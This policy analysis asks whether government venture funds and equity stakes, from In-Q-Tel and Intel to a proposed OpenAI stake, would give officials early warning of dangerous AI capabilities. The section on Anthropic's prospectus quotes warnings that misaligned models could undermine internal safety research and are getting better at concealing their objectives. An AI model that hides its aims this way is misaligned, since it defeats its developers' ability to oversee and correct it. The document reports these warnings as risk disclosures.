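In-Q-Tel's best-known successes are Keyhole and Palantir. Keyhole made mapping software, and In-Q-Tel invested in it in 2003, when it was trying to build a tool for the Pentagon's mapping agency. Within weeks, according to In-Q-Tel, the agency was using the software to support American troops in Iraq. Google later bought the company and turned the product into Google Earth. Palantir, whose software combines large amounts of data from different sources, had a market value of about $250 billion by mid-2025, although its 2024 revenue was under $3 billion.

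In both cases the agencies got a useful product early. But neither company was hiding an ability from officials. Both wanted the government as a customer, so they had every reason to show what their software could do.

By 2014, more than 70 percent of the companies that In-Q-Tel had backed had run a trial inside an intelligence agency, according to Smith. Mara found that only about 25 percent of the companies backed by In-Q-Tel and OnPoint went on to win government contracts. Both figures can be right, because a company can run a trial without winning a contract. Mara's figure may also be too low if it is based on public contract records, as some of Mara's other figures are, because those records leave out secret purchases. Mara also warned that In-Q-Tel's own count of more than 100 successful transfers included prototypes and field trials that might never lead to a purchase.

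Reinert could find only one full outside review of In-Q-Tel, from 2001. Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit, carried it out at the CIA's request with a panel of 30 people from private business. The panel and its staff conducted more than 100 interviews over six months. Several members began as sceptics, but the panel concluded that In-Q-Tel's approach "makes sense" and that its progress was impressive for a two-year-old venture. By then the fund had chosen 23 projects and had three pilots in place, including a tool for briefing the president-elect.

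Those conclusions deserve some weight, though the panel had little evidence to work with so early. It also found that Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each judged success differently and had no agreed measures. Its members were not all outsiders to the venture business, since one was a general partner at Greylock. By 2013, Greylock was investing alongside In-Q-Tel and had a partner on In-Q-Tel's board, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013).

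The panel asked for a full assessment by July 2004, when the fund's first charter ran out. The CIA renewed the charter without one, and Reinert found in 2013 that no independent body had fully assessed In-Q-Tel since 2001. Meanwhile, the White House decided to stop funding NASA's short-lived venture fund, and *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* (Osama, 2008) called for judging all such funds on evidence instead of ideology.

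German's long 2025 profile mentions no newer review. Its evidence comes mostly from In-Q-Tel's executives and founders, a private investor who has worked with the fund, and companies the fund has backed. German also draws on interviews that In-Q-Tel helped arrange between Belko and the heads of such companies.

None of In-Q-Tel's measures of success involved warning anybody of a danger. In 2000 the CIA team that set it up wrote that the most important measure would be whether CIA offices accepted its products. The 2001 panel recommended judging it by how fast it got technology into the CIA, whether the technology reached the point of use, and how close the fund came to covering its own costs. In 2025 Bowsher described the goal as "pilots and adoptions". Nobody seems to have counted the fund's warnings, so the record can't show that it was bad at giving them.

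### What In-Q-Tel could see of frontier AI

No leading AI laboratory is among In-Q-Tel's publicly known investments, though the fund does not disclose everything it owns and could hold a secret stake. It has backed many companies whose products use AI, including some that translate languages or search large collections of text. It has also backed Dreadnode, which works on AI and security testing. A company like that could tell In-Q-Tel a lot about how well AI models can hack. But it could normally test only models that their developers had already opened to outsiders, so it would miss the period when developers were using a model only internally.

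This gap is unsurprising given how In-Q-Tel works. Its scouts hear from companies that want an investor or a customer, so they may not hear about a new model that a company is using only internally. The fund also looks for technology that is nearly ready. It hopes for a finished product within three years of investing, and the 2001 panel noted that it had less interest than DARPA in work beyond the state of the art. This approach is sensible for a fund that has to deliver usable software, but it steers the fund away from research with unpredictable results.

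Buying into a leading AI laboratory now would be a different kind of investment from anything In-Q-Tel has done. It receives about $100 million a year from taxpayers, according to German. If it spent all of that on shares in a company worth $852 billion, it would own

$100 million ÷ $852 billion ≈ 0.012 percent

of the company, with nothing left for any other investment that year. Its entire assets, roughly $1 billion, would buy about 0.12 percent. A more typical purchase, the $600,000 of equity in a large In-Q-Tel deal, would buy about 0.00007 percent.

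In-Q-Tel has never depended on the size of its stakes, though. In 2012 the CIA's director said that private venture firms invested $9 in its companies for every $1 it invested, and by 2025 the fund put the figure at around $40. Start-ups accepted its observers anyway, probably because it offered things that other investors could not, such as paid development work and introductions to secretive customers. Before dealing with In-Q-Tel, 26.3 percent of the companies in Mara's survey thought they were highly or extremely likely to sell to the government, and 78.9 percent thought so afterwards.

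OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government shares directly, so it has little need for a venture fund to introduce it to officials. In-Q-Tel would have little to offer OpenAI in exchange for a board observer seat.

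## Conflicts of interest in government venture funds

In-Q-Tel finds and judges start-ups with the help of people who know the technology industry well, many of whom also make money from it. Even if they behave perfectly, they can have a conflict of interest, because they could personally gain or lose from decisions they make for the fund. There is good evidence that people at In-Q-Tel had conflicts, but much less that the conflicts did any damage. The worry for a government that wants early warning is that such people might steer a fund towards the wrong companies or keep quiet about a danger.

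### Trustees with links to funded companies

A board of trustees oversees In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital firm. The Wall Street Journal's *CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) reported that nearly half of the 12 trustees had a financial connection to a company the fund had backed. It also reported that In-Q-Tel had invested at least 17 times in businesses with a financial link to a trustee, and that in three cases a trustee sat on the company's board.

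The reporters used investment records and interviews with past and present officials. They could not check everything, because In-Q-Tel had left more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments unannounced, so the 17 linked companies they found are a minimum. Those 17 are about 5 percent of all the investments, or 8 percent of the announced ones if all 17 were announced.

Many of the links were indirect. Three In-Q-Tel trustees worked for larger venture capital firms, and the fund had invested in at least 13 businesses in which those firms already held stakes. Earlier shareholders can gain a lot from such an investment. In-Q-Tel found that each dollar it put into a small business typically drew $15 from other investors. The extra money made the business more likely to survive and made its shares and stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) more valuable.

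In 2006, Charles Boyd, a retired four-star Air Force general, joined the boards of both In-Q-Tel and Forterra Systems, a California start-up that made virtual-reality software. Forterra needed money, and its products had little commercial appeal. Boyd recommended it to In-Q-Tel while sitting on both boards, and the fund invested in 2007. Forterra then developed some tools that the military found useful and won government contracts, but it attracted too few commercial customers. It sold off parts of its business and closed in 2010. The buyer also had an In-Q-Tel trustee on its board.

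In-Q-Tel and the other investors lost heavily. Boyd had stock options but received nothing for them. He told the newspaper that Forterra's only payment to him was $5,000 as it was closing down, and that he took no part in In-Q-Tel's decision. In-Q-Tel says this was the only time it funded a company on the recommendation of a trustee who sat on that company's board.

Boyd hardly profited. Nobody has disclosed how much taxpayers lost, and the loss may have been ordinary bad luck, since many start-ups fail. But Forterra got help from Boyd that other struggling start-ups did not. Its former marketing chief, Chris Badger, was glad to have Boyd "open those doors for us", and recalled discussions inside the company about whether In-Q-Tel's way of funding firms did much for taxpayers.

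Peter Barris, an In-Q-Tel trustee since 2006, was one of the heads of the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, which already held a stake in the data-storage start-up Cleversafe when In-Q-Tel invested in 2010. New Enterprise later increased its stake to 25 percent, and Barris joined Cleversafe's board. Cleversafe sold for $1.3 billion in 2015, so a 25 percent stake would have been worth about $325 million. Barris had neither recommended In-Q-Tel's investment nor voted on it, and he thought In-Q-Tel had arguably gained more from New Enterprise than New Enterprise had from In-Q-Tel. That is plausible, since New Enterprise invested first and probably put in far more.

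### In-Q-Tel's rules

In-Q-Tel lets trustees recommend companies they have ties to, as long as they disclose the ties to the fund and to the CIA. They must then stay out of any review or vote on the company. Boyd said he did this, but he had already given Forterra the introduction it needed. A recommendation doesn't guarantee an investment. Barris told the Wall Street Journal that he had suggested companies connected to New Enterprise at least three times, and In-Q-Tel had not invested in any of them.

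The fund's main defence is that it needs people with connections. Jeffrey Smith, its outside lawyer, who helped design it while he was the CIA's general counsel, said that the board has to know what it is doing and that the rules strike a balance. Ronald Gilson, a Columbia University law professor who has written about venture capital and had no such role in the fund, described much the same trade-off, in which people with no commercial ties to the industry would be independent but not much use.

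Stricter rules might also slow the fund down. In Nextgov's *Risky business*, the president of the venture capital industry association warned that entrepreneurs and private investors would quickly walk away from a government fund that became bureaucratic.

The fund's chief executive had a conflict too. In 2016 Christopher Darby was also non-executive chairman of Endgame, a cybersecurity company. In-Q-Tel did not invest in Endgame, but some of Endgame's competitors asked In-Q-Tel for money. Darby said he stayed out of those requests, and that his Endgame stock options were trivial compared with his pay of about $2 million a year from In-Q-Tel. People familiar with the arrangement said the CIA had reviewed and approved it.

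The CIA is a useful check on In-Q-Tel but not a disinterested one, since it founded the fund and is its main customer. Under the original arrangement, In-Q-Tel didn't need the agency's approval for its deals, according to the CIA's 2000 article. By 2016 it was running almost all of its investment decisions past the agency. Independent scrutiny, however, decreased. The 2001 review by business executives was the fourth in In-Q-Tel's two years of existence, and Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) quoted the panel's chairman calling that "a bit excessive". Twelve years later, Reinert could find no full independent review since.

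### Staff who invested alongside the fund

In its early years In-Q-Tel also required its employees to invest in the companies it backed. A staff fund put one dollar into shares for every three that In-Q-Tel invested. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that employees had to contribute 20 percent of their pay, while Reinert gives a range of 20 to 40 percent. When In-Q-Tel sold a successful investment, the staff fund sold too. Employees also shared any losses.

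Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, defended its employee investment scheme as a way to compete for staff. Technology companies could offer stock options and venture firms could offer a share of profits, but In-Q-Tel could offer neither. The scheme also gave employees a reason to avoid bad investments, because they had to take part in every purchase of shares and couldn't put their money only into the most promising companies. Trustees did not take part, and Louie gave his profits to a charity for the families of CIA officers killed in the line of duty.

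Critics objected that In-Q-Tel employees were profiting from the way they spent public money. Most of the money in a typical deal paid for development work, which could raise the value of the shares staff had bought. Employees also knew which products the intelligence agencies wanted, usually before other investors did. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but In-Q-Tel's staff worked for a private non-profit.

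The scheme attracted public attention in 2005 because of Ionatron, an Arizona company developing a weapon that sent an electric shock along a laser beam. In-Q-Tel thought the weapon might stop cars carrying bombs without killing anyone. In October 2003 it agreed to pay for development and obtained the right to buy $500,000 of Ionatron's stock, which it did at less than $1 a share. Ionatron became publicly traded in 2004 and began publicising the government's interest in its technology. In March 2005, when the price had passed $10, In-Q-Tel sold its shares for more than $5 million.

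More than 45 employees made money from the sale, and 17 of them made over $50,000 each. Because the share price fell soon afterwards, a New York Post columnist called it a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which shareholders talk up a stock and then sell it. The evidence for this is thin, since Ionatron itself publicised the government's interest, and in August the shares were still at $8.26, more than eight times what In-Q-Tel had paid. The broader complaint, that employees had personally profited from managing government money, was accurate.

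Darby ended the scheme in 2007, although Reinert was still describing it as current in 2013. In-Q-Tel had about 55 employees when the scheme ended and nearly 200 by 2025, so the fund could evidently recruit without it. Higher pay may have helped. The chief executive earned $965,023 in 2010 and about twice that by 2016. When German raised the $2 million salary with Sue Gordon, a former CIA officer who helped to start the fund, she replied that the head of the defence company Northrop Grumman earned far more. Pay at venture capital firms is a closer comparison, and it also makes the salary look reasonable. Reinert cites an estimate that a typical managing partner at a successful Silicon Valley firm earns $1 million to $5 million a year before bonuses.

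### Objections to the CIA as an investor

Reinert's wider objection was that In-Q-Tel's shareholdings could draw the CIA into disputes abroad. The Ontario inquiry over patients' records, which cleared the fund, involved Initiate Systems, a company that also had operations in Chicago, London and Sydney. Reinert wondered what would happen if such a company had customers in China.

Reinert's other example was Kim Jeong-hun, a nominee for a ministerial post in South Korea in 2013, who had been an In-Q-Tel director and sat on a CIA advisory committee. South Korean politicians and newspapers questioned where his loyalties would lie in a dispute with the United States. Neither case revealed any spying, but both show that an association with the CIA can cause trouble years later for people and companies that have done nothing wrong.

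Reinert proposed that In-Q-Tel stop buying shares, and also wanted the CIA to give up its observer seat on the fund's board. Giving up the seat might reassure foreign governments, but the CIA would then know less about the fund, including its trustees' conflicts of interest.

Carlson (2006), in *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector*, reported a different objection, from Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Harper argued that In-Q-Tel's money could draw companies away from consumer products and towards surveillance technology. The director of the Pentagon's DeVenCI programme saw such influence as a benefit, because early knowledge of commercial technology let the military shape it. An In-Q-Tel vice president replied that the fund encouraged companies to keep selling to ordinary customers. But after investing in CyPhy Works, a drone maker with an In-Q-Tel trustee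 on its board, the fund suggested changes that led to a new surveillance drone, which the US government now uses.

### The Army's fund and NASA's

The Army and NASA copied In-Q-Tel but dealt with the pay problem differently. Each set up a non-profit body and had a for-profit company manage the investments, so the managers could earn what private investors earn. This avoided making government or non-profit staff shareholders, but it also let people whose income depended on profits choose the investments.

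Congress provided the first $25 million for the Army's fund, OnPoint Technologies, which started in 2003. The Army limited it to batteries and other power technology, and required it to invest alongside private funds, partly as an outside check on its choices. Osama reports that the Army kept adding money until 2007, when the Bush administration stopped funding it. By then OnPoint had an endowment of $60 million and hoped to keep going by reinvesting its profits. It was still operating in January 2008, when Osama wrote. Osama had worked on the study team that helped to propose and create the fund, and so was not a neutral observer.

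NASA's fund, Red Planet Capital, lasted about three months. It began in November 2006 with $11 million of a planned $75 million over five years, and looked for companies whose products might help with space missions. Its managers wrote 90 notes for NASA on outside technologies, more than the 75 they had promised for a full year. Private investors later financed 30 of the opportunities, and NASA decided to invest in one. As with In-Q-Tel, most of what the agency learned concerned companies it had not invested in.

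In February 2007 the White House budget office proposed ending funding for Red Planet and 141 other programmes. The office's director, Rob Portman, said, "We don't think the government ought to be investing in venture capital." This was an objection in principle, and nobody at the press conference offered evidence of misconduct or poor results. Osama thought the real motive was probably saving money. One of Red Planet's managers then sought private money for a new fund that would use the contacts and expertise built with public money.

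The same principle would have ruled out In-Q-Tel, which kept its funding. An agency that relied on a venture fund for warnings could lose them in similar budget cuts.

### How a conflict could distort a warning

Trustees' ties could lead a fund to look closely at their friends' start-ups and miss a dangerous one elsewhere. This effect seems to have been small at In-Q-Tel. By 2014 the fund had dealt with 4,700 companies, according to Smith, including some that its staff had cold-called. With only 17 known links among 325 investments, trustees' connections can hardly have determined most of what its scouts saw.

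A fund might also keep quiet about a danger at a company it partly owns. Suppose In-Q-Tel and its staff had held $6 million of shares in a software company under the old scheme. The employees' quarter would have been worth $1.5 million, or $30,000 each for a staff of 50. If one of them discovered that the software could help attackers break into hospitals, reporting it might have made the shares worthless. Most people would probably still report something that serious, but they might ask for another round of tests first or understate the problem. A delay of a few weeks can use up much of the warning time.

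There is no public evidence that anyone at In-Q-Tel ever held back or softened a warning. This is limited reassurance because the fund is secretive, and outsiders don't know the names of many of the companies, let alone what the fund told the agencies about them. The disclosure and recusal rules, as the Wall Street Journal described them, keep a trustee out of decisions about investing in a company, but they don't require a trustee who learns of a danger while serving on the company's board to tell the CIA. Such a trustee would normally also owe the company confidentiality.

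Some reasons for silence come from the fund's own interests rather than anyone's personal finances. In-Q-Tel depends on founders being willing to show it their work, and fewer would do so if it had a reputation for reporting them to regulators. The companies in Mara's study welcomed information-sharing because it might bring them customers. A fund may also hesitate to call a product dangerous if it paid for that product's development at the request of an intelligence agency. Recusing individuals does not help with either problem, because the whole fund shares the interest. A government that both regulates a company and owns shares in it faces a similar problem on a larger scale.

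Some companies might refuse the fund's money and the scrutiny that comes with it. Some that accepted asked In-Q-Tel not to publicise the investment, which suggests that the connection can be embarrassing. Others valued the In-Q-Tel name. Mara's survey covered only companies that had taken the money, so we can't tell from it how many turned it down. A cybersecurity start-up might reasonably have hesitated to show its plans to a fund whose chief executive also chaired Endgame, even if he promised not to look. Dushnitsky and Shaver found the same reluctance among founders whose inventions a corporate investor could copy.

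These problems would be harder to manage with frontier AI than with start-ups. A trustee with ties to one start-up out of 1,000 can step aside from decisions about it without much loss. But only a few companies build frontier models, and many of the people who understand the work have worked for one, own shares in one, or have backed a rival. If a fund watched five developers and each trustee had to avoid every matter involving a company they had ties to or its competitors, some trustees could take part in few decisions. The fund could make trustees sell their shares before they joined. That would remove the financial conflict, but trustees could still be influenced by former colleagues or the prospect of a future job.

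## Government stakes in Intel and, as proposed, in OpenAI

The conflicts of interest at In-Q-Tel mostly involved individuals, who could disclose them and step aside. Stepping aside is harder when the government is a large shareholder, because every official who regulates the company works for one of its owners. The US government has been a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI, a much more valuable company, discussed giving it a 5% stake. Stakes of that size could come with better access than a venture fund gets, but so far the size of a government's stake has had little to do with how much it can learn about the company.

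### Intel

In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, to the US Department of Commerce for $8.9 billion. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator, all of this money came from programmes that already supported Intel. About $5.7 billion was from a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

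When Intel announced the deal, it described the government's stake as "passive ownership, with no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The purchase agreement that Intel (2025) published fits this description, as its table of contents has no heading for a board seat, regular reports or factory visits. The longest part, about 12 of the 27 pages before the annexes, covers how Commerce can sell its shares. Intel did vouch for the accuracy of its accounts when it signed, but those are public.

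Commerce also gave up most of its voting power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that non-voting shares would tie the government's hands, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The shares do carry votes, but Commerce must cast them for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, with a few exceptions, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

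The agreement suggests that Commerce cared more about Intel's factories than about inside information. Commerce can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. Intel could hardly sell half of that business in secret, so Commerce doesn't need inside information to enforce the term.

The deal may even have reduced what officials know about Intel. CHIPS Act grants normally pay out as a company reaches milestones in building its factories, so it has to show the government its progress. In return for the shares, the Commerce Department released the rest of Intel's grant early and agreed to treat the company's obligations under it as discharged, as far as the law allowed. The conditions on Secure Enclave, Intel's chip program for the military, stayed in place. The military therefore probably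 learns more about Intel's work as a customer than Commerce does as a shareholder.

The Commerce Department would be well placed to use any warning about frontier AI progress, because it houses CAISI and administers the export controls that limit which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. But its Intel shares give it no such warning to pass on to CAISI or to the officials who run the export controls.

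### US Steel and ByteDance

Some much smaller holdings come with better access. In June 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $15 billion, and the Trump administration made a golden share a condition of the merger. *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, treats the golden share as the first of more than a dozen direct stakes the administration has taken in companies.

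The golden share in US Steel, which pays no dividend, lets the president appoint one independent director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or reducing promised investment.

A veto right can also give the government limited information about a company's plans, because the company has to reveal a plan to ask for consent. A golden share in an AI developer could work this way if the decisions requiring consent included starting to use a new model internally. Officials would then hear about each model before staff began using it, provided the company obeyed.

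Breaking the rule would be easier for an AI developer than for a steelmaker, because a developer could use a new model internally for months with few outsiders aware of it, while a steelmaker's workers would notice a plant closing. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there, and it dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly objected.

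In 2021 Chinese state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a Beijing unit of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The unit holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official from the regulator.

As a director, Wu could see company documents and question managers in a way that Intel's largest shareholders cannot, and Wu's employer had the power to act on what it heard. But the seat covered only one subsidiary, and its apparent purpose was control over news and video. The seat probably added little to what the Chinese state could find out anyway, since its regulators can demand a great deal even from companies in which the state owns no shares.

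| Holding | Size | Board seats for the state | What the state can learn through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (2025) | 9.9 percent | None | What Intel publishes |
| US Steel (2025) | One golden share | One director | Board papers, and plans that need consent |
| ByteDance's Beijing unit (2021) | 1 percent | One of three directors | The unit's board papers |
| OpenAI (proposed, 2026) | 5 percent | None reported | No access reported |
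| Sanders's bill (proposed, 2026) | 50 percent of each large AI company | As many as the shares can elect | Whatever directors can find out |

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI first raised the idea of giving the government shares with the White House more than a year before the public heard about it, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a financial stake in AI.

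On 4 June the news outlet NOTUS reported that US officials were considering taking stakes in leading AI companies. President Trump confirmed the report the next day and said he would probably meet "all the big" developers the following week, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). The report named no companies, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been in Washington that week to see officials. Trump said a government stake "could be a beautiful thing".

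The Financial Times reported a figure at the beginning of July. OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 percent of its shares, which would be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

at the company's valuation in March. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading US developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska's fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend each year.

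The stated purpose of the proposed OpenAI stake was to share the profits of AI with the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions the alternative of putting AI shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Neither Axios nor NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) mentions a board seat, information rights or access to test results. The managers of a dividend fund would have little use for these, since they would need to know what the shares were worth and how much to pay out.

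The reported offer came days after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, so officials were already getting involved in unreleased models without the government owning shares in the company. A stake might still have helped informally, since companies tend to be responsive to large shareholders. But OpenAI was already in regular contact with the White House, and Axios wrote that it was unclear what a stake would achieve beyond a closer relationship. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

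NBC Palm Springs reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported its plan. Anthropic had argued for investment accounts for all citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, had called for the federal government to send cheques to replace lost income. Both proposals would share wealth, but neither includes an offer to hand over shares.

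The main published accounts of the talks, from June and July 2026, describe an early discussion, and it is unclear whether the talks have progressed as of December. Axios and NBC Palm Springs both reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the Intel deal relied on the existing CHIPS Act. Such a law could include a right to information about unreleased models, though Congress could also create that right without the government taking any shares.

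### Sanders's bill

In a video in early June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed giving the public a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, paid in shares (Fortune, 2026). The text of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which followed on 18 June, is broader, covering any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers for them, or advanced robotics.

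A company would have to pay in new shares rather than existing ones, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

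Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists that congressional leaders draw up, would manage the fund from within the Treasury. They would appoint as many directors of each company as the fund's shares could elect. The directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and several other goals, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

The proposed OpenAI stake would give officials far more access than Intel's terms do. Directors of American companies generally have a right to see the company's records and question its managers. OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a government director who asked for the test results of an unreleased model. With about half the board seats, the fund's directors could also press for an answer between meetings.

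But the bill does not require companies to report what their models can do, so the directors would have to think to ask. Its section on information reporting applies to customers, who would tell the tax authorities how much they had spent on AI and with whom. The bill also does not set up a way for directors to warn CAISI or another agency that could act. The commission would publish reports on its directors' work, but these would not have to reveal important non-public information about a company.

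The bill would require one commissioner to have experience with AI and another to represent public safety or national security. It would bar anyone who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years from joining the commission, and bar commissioners from working for one for five years after leaving. These rules address the problem of In-Q-Tel's trustees, but they would exclude many experts.

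The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

### What shareholders of a listed company learn

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares on a stock exchange. Once a company lists, a government can buy its shares like any other investor, but it doesn't need to buy any to read everything the company must publish. The best evidence of what an AI company would have to publish is Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files before it first sells stock to the public. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026.

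*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), covering a further filing on 2 November, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and total future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

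These figures suggest that Anthropic will train larger models, but they don't show what those models will be able to do. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is more useful than the accounts, because officials can learn from it which kind of capability to ask about.

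Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic uses its models internally to write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, "could undermine that work". It adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

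These are striking warnings for a company to give investors, but none of those Nolan quotes mentions an unreleased model, gives a test score or describes a particular dangerous ability. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from disappointed investors, so they list what could go wrong without saying how likely it is. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus downplays the danger quite a lot.

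Even if accounts described new models, they would arrive late. Anthropic's third quarter ended on 30 September, and the filing with its revenue came 33 days later. If that filing had listed every model that entered internal use during the quarter, officials would have learned of a model first used on 30 September after 33 days, and of one first used on 1 July after 124 days. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement. Officials would have learned of a model with the same lead time before it was announced only if its internal use had begun in roughly the last ten days of the quarter.

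Listing could also make it harder for a company to share non-public information with a government shareholder. Under the US rule Regulation FD, a listed company generally has to publish any important non-public information it gives to shareholders who might trade on it, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. A government could agree to this, but would then have to be careful about selling its shares and about whom it told. An agency that receives the information in its role as a regulator doesn't have this problem.

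Shares might not give a government much influence. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's founders would largely control the company through a special class of share. A government with 5 percent of the ordinary shares could ask for test results but could not outvote managers who refused.

### When the owner is also the regulator

Critics of state shareholding argue that a government cannot regulate a company well if it owns part of it. They worry that the government would go easy on the company to protect its profits, favour it over rivals, or use regulatory powers to get more shares. These are separate concerns, so answering one may not answer the others.

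Profit is the easiest of the three to quantify. The US government already gets 21 cents of each dollar of taxable corporate profit through tax. The 5 percent stake OpenAI offered would give it a claim on about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, and the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill would give it a claim on 39.5 cents. On this simple measure, OpenAI's offer would increase the government's current share of the company's profits by about a fifth, and Sanders's bill would nearly triple it.

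The political effect could be larger than this, because a share price is much more visible than a tax receipt. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, which made the whole block set aside for the government worth more than $40 billion. A Commerce official who restricted Intel's sales would be putting a celebrated success at risk.

Regular payments to the public would add to the pressure. Sanders's fund would pay out 5 percent of the market value of its shares each year. If the first payment were $1,000 a person and AI shares then fell by a fifth and stayed down for a year, the next payment would be about $800. Voters might blame the drop on a regulator that had just delayed a model.

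A government also has reason to be stricter than a private owner. If an AI model helped attackers shut down hospitals or power stations, the government would bear much of the cost, which could easily exceed the value of its shares. But the loss from delaying a release is immediate and easy to measure, while the harm from allowing it may never happen. A shareholding would probably affect close decisions more than obvious ones, and decisions about early warnings are often close because the first signs of a dangerous ability tend to be ambiguous.

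Favouritism is harder to show. OPB reported that when the government bought into Intel, some analysts wondered whether companies that wanted to please Trump would order more Intel chips. American Action Forum expects suppliers to ask "who has the best relationship with the White House?" instead of who has the best product. These are predictions, and the rise in Intel's share price doesn't confirm them, because other chipmakers' shares also rose strongly over the same period.

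A government stake in one AI developer could reduce what the government learns about the others, even if it never favours the company it partly owns. In 2026 the White House influenced when both OpenAI and Anthropic could release new models. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic would have had reason to doubt any decision that held back its own model, and to worry about where its test results might end up. A developer with such doubts would probably share less with the government.

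There is better evidence that governments use their powers to obtain shares. The US Steel golden share was a condition of a merger that the government could have blocked. Intel had to issue stock to receive money from programmes that already supported it, and it warned investors that other agencies might try to turn grants into shares. OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was delaying one of the company's models, but OpenAI had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so the delay can't have been the original reason for it.

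Anthropic might be more exposed to this kind of pressure. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. There is no public sign that the government has asked Anthropic for shares to settle the dispute. But a developer that expected the government to demand equity after learning of a powerful model would have a good reason not to disclose it.

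Supporters of government stakes have proposed ways to reduce these conflicts.

Passive or non-voting shares limit what the government can do to a company, which is why Intel's terms reassured some investors. The government still has a profit motive, because a passive shareholder gains just as much from a rising share price. It also keeps its other powers. Intel told its investors that the government's influence over laws and regulations could put off potential partners, even though the government had promised to vote with the board. To seem harmless, a government gives up board seats and access to information, the rights that would have let it learn about the company.

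A separate fund with its own managers would keep the officials who decide on a model's release away from daily decisions about the shares. Sanders's bill would also give commissioners fixed terms and ban them from owning AI shares. But elected politicians would still appoint the commissioners and spend the fund's income.

Alaska's fund avoids part of this problem because it spreads its money across financial markets, so the dividend does not depend on any one company. An AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares and buying others, but it would lose any access the shares had given it. Sanders's bill does not provide for this, and says that payments must not require the fund to sell shares.

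Separating the fund from the regulators would block useful warnings as well as improper influence. Congress could require the fund's directors to report dangerous capabilities to CAISI while forbidding regulators to discuss pending decisions with the fund. This seems workable, but a law requiring companies to report to CAISI themselves would be more direct.

Altman's proposal that all leading US developers give the government the same percentage stake is the best answer to favouritism, since the government would have less reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. It would still have some reason to prefer established companies to newcomers in which it owned nothing, and its profit motive would be stronger. If a 50 percent stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $700 billion, about 16 times as much as the OpenAI stake alone.

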